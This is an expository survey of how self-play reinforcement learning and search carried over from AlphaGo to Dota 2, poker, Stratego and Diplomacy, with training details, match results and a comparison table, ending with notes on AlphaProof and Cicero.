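*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares Dota 2 with chess and Go. A Dota 2 game lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At each step the program chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, compared with about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Dota 2 also has many more steps than StarCraft II, where each player makes 1,250 decisions, but it has far fewer options per step, largely because each copy of the network controls a single hero.

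OpenAI Five used no human games and no search. Five copies of one network played as a team, and in training they played against their latest version in 80 percent of games and older versions in the rest. Human knowledge came in through the reward, which counted events such as hero deaths and resources collected as well as the result. The developers wrote this reward at the start of the project from their own familiarity with the game, and Berner and colleagues say the extra signals were important for successful training. Hand-written rules also decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities.

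The program played a reduced game with 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, compared with about 2 × 10^16 for the full set. OpenAI also removed the items that let one player temporarily control several units. That restriction matters for a comparison with StarCraft II, where controlling many units is most of what a player does.

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, for 180 days spread over ten months. Compared with AlphaGo, its network was 20 times larger, it trained 25 times longer, and it processed 50 to 150 times as much data in each update. Some of this training was needed because the team changed the program and the game version along the way. When the team trained a new agent from scratch with the final settings, it needed two months and a fifth of the computation, and it won over 98 percent of games against the original.

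OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, and without them the figure is 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine teams won at least once. The public games were a harder test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, because players knew they were facing the program and could play it again.

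The game's length was less of an obstacle than it looks. Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with different horizons (how far into the future rewards count). Longer horizons gave better results, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

Results from Generals.io, a small real-time strategy game, suggest that agents can do without some of the help OpenAI Five needed when the game takes little compute to simulate. An earlier agent that relied on human games, shaped rewards and a population of opponents reached the top 25 on the public ladder. Straka and colleagues trained an agent without any of these, and it came first. The comparison is not controlled, since the new agent also had a far faster simulator, which runs about 43 million turns a second on one graphics processor. StarCraft II's engine runs a few hundred steps a second on a processor thread.

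### Poker: search over beliefs

AlphaGo's search fails in poker, as it did in the modified rock-paper-scissors, because the value of an action, such as a bet, depends on how often the player chooses it. Poker researchers kept search but changed the definition of a position.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a simple card game in which each player holds one of 52 cards but never sees it. On each turn a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with every card they might hold, and a referee who can see the card acts on those probabilities. Everyone can then work out from the action how likely each card is. For example, if a player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak card, and announces an 80 percent chance of raising with the strong one and a 20 percent chance with the weak one, then after a raise there is an 80 percent chance that the card is strong.

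ReBeL represents a position in a card game as the public bets plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, so nothing about the position is secret. It trains its networks on such positions through self-play and searches during both training and play, as AlphaZero does. Instead of looking for a single best move, its search adjusts the probabilities of both players' moves over many rounds until neither player could gain much by changing them. In a game without hidden information, ReBeL becomes an algorithm much like AlphaZero.

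ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading specialist in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, over 7,500 hands. It won 165 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard deviation of 69. Kim had done best of the four professionals who lost to an earlier program, Libratus. That match ended in January 2017, according to *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on another poker program. AlphaGo Master's online wins came in the same month, so programs overtook the best humans at Go and two-player poker at about the same time, by different methods.

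The method needs a lot of computation because the network needs a probability for every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the approach becomes intractable in games where players share little public knowledge. They also used knowledge of typical bet sizes to limit the program to at most nine actions at each decision. *Student of Games* (2021) later combined search, self-play and the same kind of reasoning about equilibria in one algorithm that plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which players track a hidden fugitive.

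### Stratego: hidden information on a huge scale

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a board, then take turns moving them and try to capture the enemy's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when that piece fights. One side can arrange its pieces in more than 10^33 ways, so a program can't use ReBeL's method of listing a probability for each.

DeepMind first approached Stratego without the search AlphaGo used. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe DeepNash, which learned from self-play without human games. They estimate the game tree at 10^535 positions, against 10^360 for Go. Self-play in such a game tends to cycle between strategies, and they consider the usual remedies (older opponents, shaped rewards, expert games) helpful but hard to tune and not easily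 transferred to new games.

DeepNash changes the payoffs instead, which is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. The equilibrium is to show heads half the time, but two learners who keep reacting to each other circle around it. DeepNash's training makes a player pay the opponent

η · ln(p / r)

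for each action, where p is the probability the player now gives the action, r is its probability in a reference policy, and η sets the size of the charge. An overused action becomes expensive, and an underused one earns a bonus. With this charge, learning settles at one point. That point isn't yet the equilibrium of the real game, so it becomes the new reference and training starts another round.

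Perolat and colleagues begin with a reference policy that shows heads 99.9 percent of the time and set the penalty weight η to 0.2. The first round settles at 90 percent heads for one player and 26 percent for the other. Continuing the calculation gives 47 and 39 percent after the second round and 48 and 50 percent after the third. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from the human policy has a similar form, but its reference policy comes from people and stays fixed.

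DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games on the website Gravon and took third place there. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that this result overstates its strength, because most strong players had left Gravon by then and its opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. Sokota and colleagues were building a rival program, but DeepNash's later results support their argument. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the top-ranked players it met.

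Their own program, Ataraxos, also learned from self-play without human games, with strong penalties and large updates early in training and weaker penalties and smaller updates later. It then brought search back for the match itself. Before each move it does the following:

1. A belief network, trained on Ataraxos's own games, guesses many complete arrangements of the hidden enemy pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from those arrangements, up to 40 moves deep, with its move network playing both sides.
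3. The value network scores the positions it reaches, and the program averages the scores for each candidate.
4. The program shifts its move probabilities towards the better candidates, pays a penalty for shifting them far, and draws its move at random from the result.

The last step is how Ataraxos avoids the rock-paper-scissors trap, because it keeps mixing its moves.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. Sokota and colleagues put Ataraxos's training cost below $8,000, and estimate DeepNash's at $3 million to $4.5 million.

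Most of that strength came from training. The move network alone was rated 2,095, and search raised the rating to 2,218. A gain of 123 points means winning about two games in three. It is close to the 153 points that search added in *AlphaStar Unplugged* and far below the 2,130 it added for AlphaGo Zero. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo compresses differences in Stratego. Their search also imitates only one step of training, so a better search might add more.

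The researchers also found that removing the penalty for straying from the move network lowered the program's rating to 1,733, far below playing without any search. The program had started to exploit quirks of its own simulated opponent that other opponents didn't share. The learned guesses about hidden pieces mattered less. When the researchers replaced them with guesses that assumed the opponent moved at random, the program with search still rated 2,148.

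Thinking longer brings limited gains in another hidden-information game, Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports 10,000-game matches between copies of the program Obscuro with different time limits. A copy with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4 percent against one with a sixteenth, and a copy with 16 seconds scored 52.3 percent against one with 8. All eight doublings from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds add up to about 240 Elo points.

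### Diplomacy: when the other players are people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders at the same time, and a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders. Hardly anyone wins without help from other players. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

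Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA, a Diplomacy program, without human games. On each turn, its policy network proposes a short list of orders for every player, and the program looks one turn ahead to find an approximate equilibrium among them. To find orders the network would never propose, it takes a good candidate and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game.

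In the full game, a single human-trained program did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did poorly among six human-trained programs. DORA had learned different habits for cooperating than people have, and there is no reason for more self-play to teach it theirs.

The remedy in Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, is a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people. Once planning has run long enough, the probability of an action is proportional to

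τ · exp(Q / λ)

where τ is the probability that a human would choose it, Q is its expected score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose action A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, and the expected scores are 0.30 and 0.35. With λ at 0.1, the program still plays A 85 percent of the time. With λ at 0.01, it plays B 94 percent of the time. The new program, Diplodocus, assumes that other players have a range of λ values, including large ones, and mostly plays with a very small λ itself.

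In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 percent of the points, and DORA averaged 13 percent. An equal share would be 14 percent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, but both versions clearly outscored DORA.

Starting from human games was not enough on its own. Against a mixed group of programs, a relative of DORA that started from human games and then trained with no penalty for departing from human play scored 15 percent. DORA scored 13 percent, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent. In AlphaStar's ablation, too, the penalty added far more than reinforcement learning from human starting weights did. But Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the penalty serves different purposes in the two games. In AlphaStar it mainly helped the agent explore and learn from fewer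 games, while in Diplomacy it keeps the program compatible with its allies.

### What could be replaced, and at what price

| | Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | Poker (ReBeL) | Stratego (Ataraxos) | Diplomacy (Diplodocus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | the map beyond the team's view | 1,326 possible hands | over 10^33 arrangements | only the orders for the current turn |
| Exact simulator | yes, but slow | yes | yes, very fast | yes |
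| Length | 20,000 steps | a few bets per hand | hundreds of moves | tens of turns |
| Protection against circles | older versions as opponents | search for an equilibrium | penalties that weaken during training | search for an equilibrium, held close to human play |
| Search during play | none | over beliefs | over guessed arrangements | one turn ahead |
| Human games | none, but hand-made rewards | none | none | yes, throughout |
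| Result | 2–0 against the world champions, with 17 heroes | beat a top specialist over 7,500 hands | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss against a four-time champion | first and third by Elo in a tournament |

All four programs learned by self-play with a policy and a value network, so this part of AlphaGo carried over most reliably. But the list includes only published successes, so it gives little indication of how often the approach fails.

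Tree search carried over least well. OpenAI did without it and needed more computing power as a result. The other three projects replaced it with methods that produce move probabilities instead of one best move, and in Stratego this added much less than search adds in Go.

In every game with two opposing sides, systems could be trained without data from human games. The Dota 2 system used hand-made rewards instead, and the Generals.io system used easier starting positions. The systems for poker and Stratego needed neither. In games where several players have to cooperate with people, Bakhtin and colleagues expect that no amount of computing power makes up for missing human data.

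The replacement that took the least computing power was the one that keeps self-play from going in circles. AlphaStar spent three quarters of its league's computing power on exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others, while Ataraxos used penalties on its own updates. But nobody has trained an adversary against Ataraxos for as long as researchers did against KataGo, so it may have weaknesses that 20 games against one champion didn't expose.

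### Outside games

Like Go, proving a theorem in a formal language suits search because the rules are exact, a computer can check every step, and nothing is hidden. In his essay for the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match in March 2026, Hassabis calls AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for such proofs, the "most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture". AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

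The connection is looser for other systems. Hassabis compares AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that found a new way to multiply matrices, to AlphaGo's search for a good move, but he doesn't say it uses the same algorithm. He also writes that an advanced version of the Gemini language model won gold at the 2025 Olympiad with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use some of AlphaGo's and AlphaZero's techniques, but he doesn't specify which. He leads the company that built all of these systems, so he has an interest in tracing their success back to AlphaGo.

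Like AlphaGo and AlphaStar, language models first learn by imitating people, in their case by predicting human text, and developers then often improve them with reinforcement learning. Hassabis doesn't claim that language models took this order from the two systems. Cicero, a program that plays the version of Diplomacy with conversation, combines a language model with a planning part that learned through self-play. The planning part had a penalty, like AlphaStar's, for straying too far from human behaviour, while the language model, which wrote the messages, learned only by imitation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that in an anonymous online league in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once.
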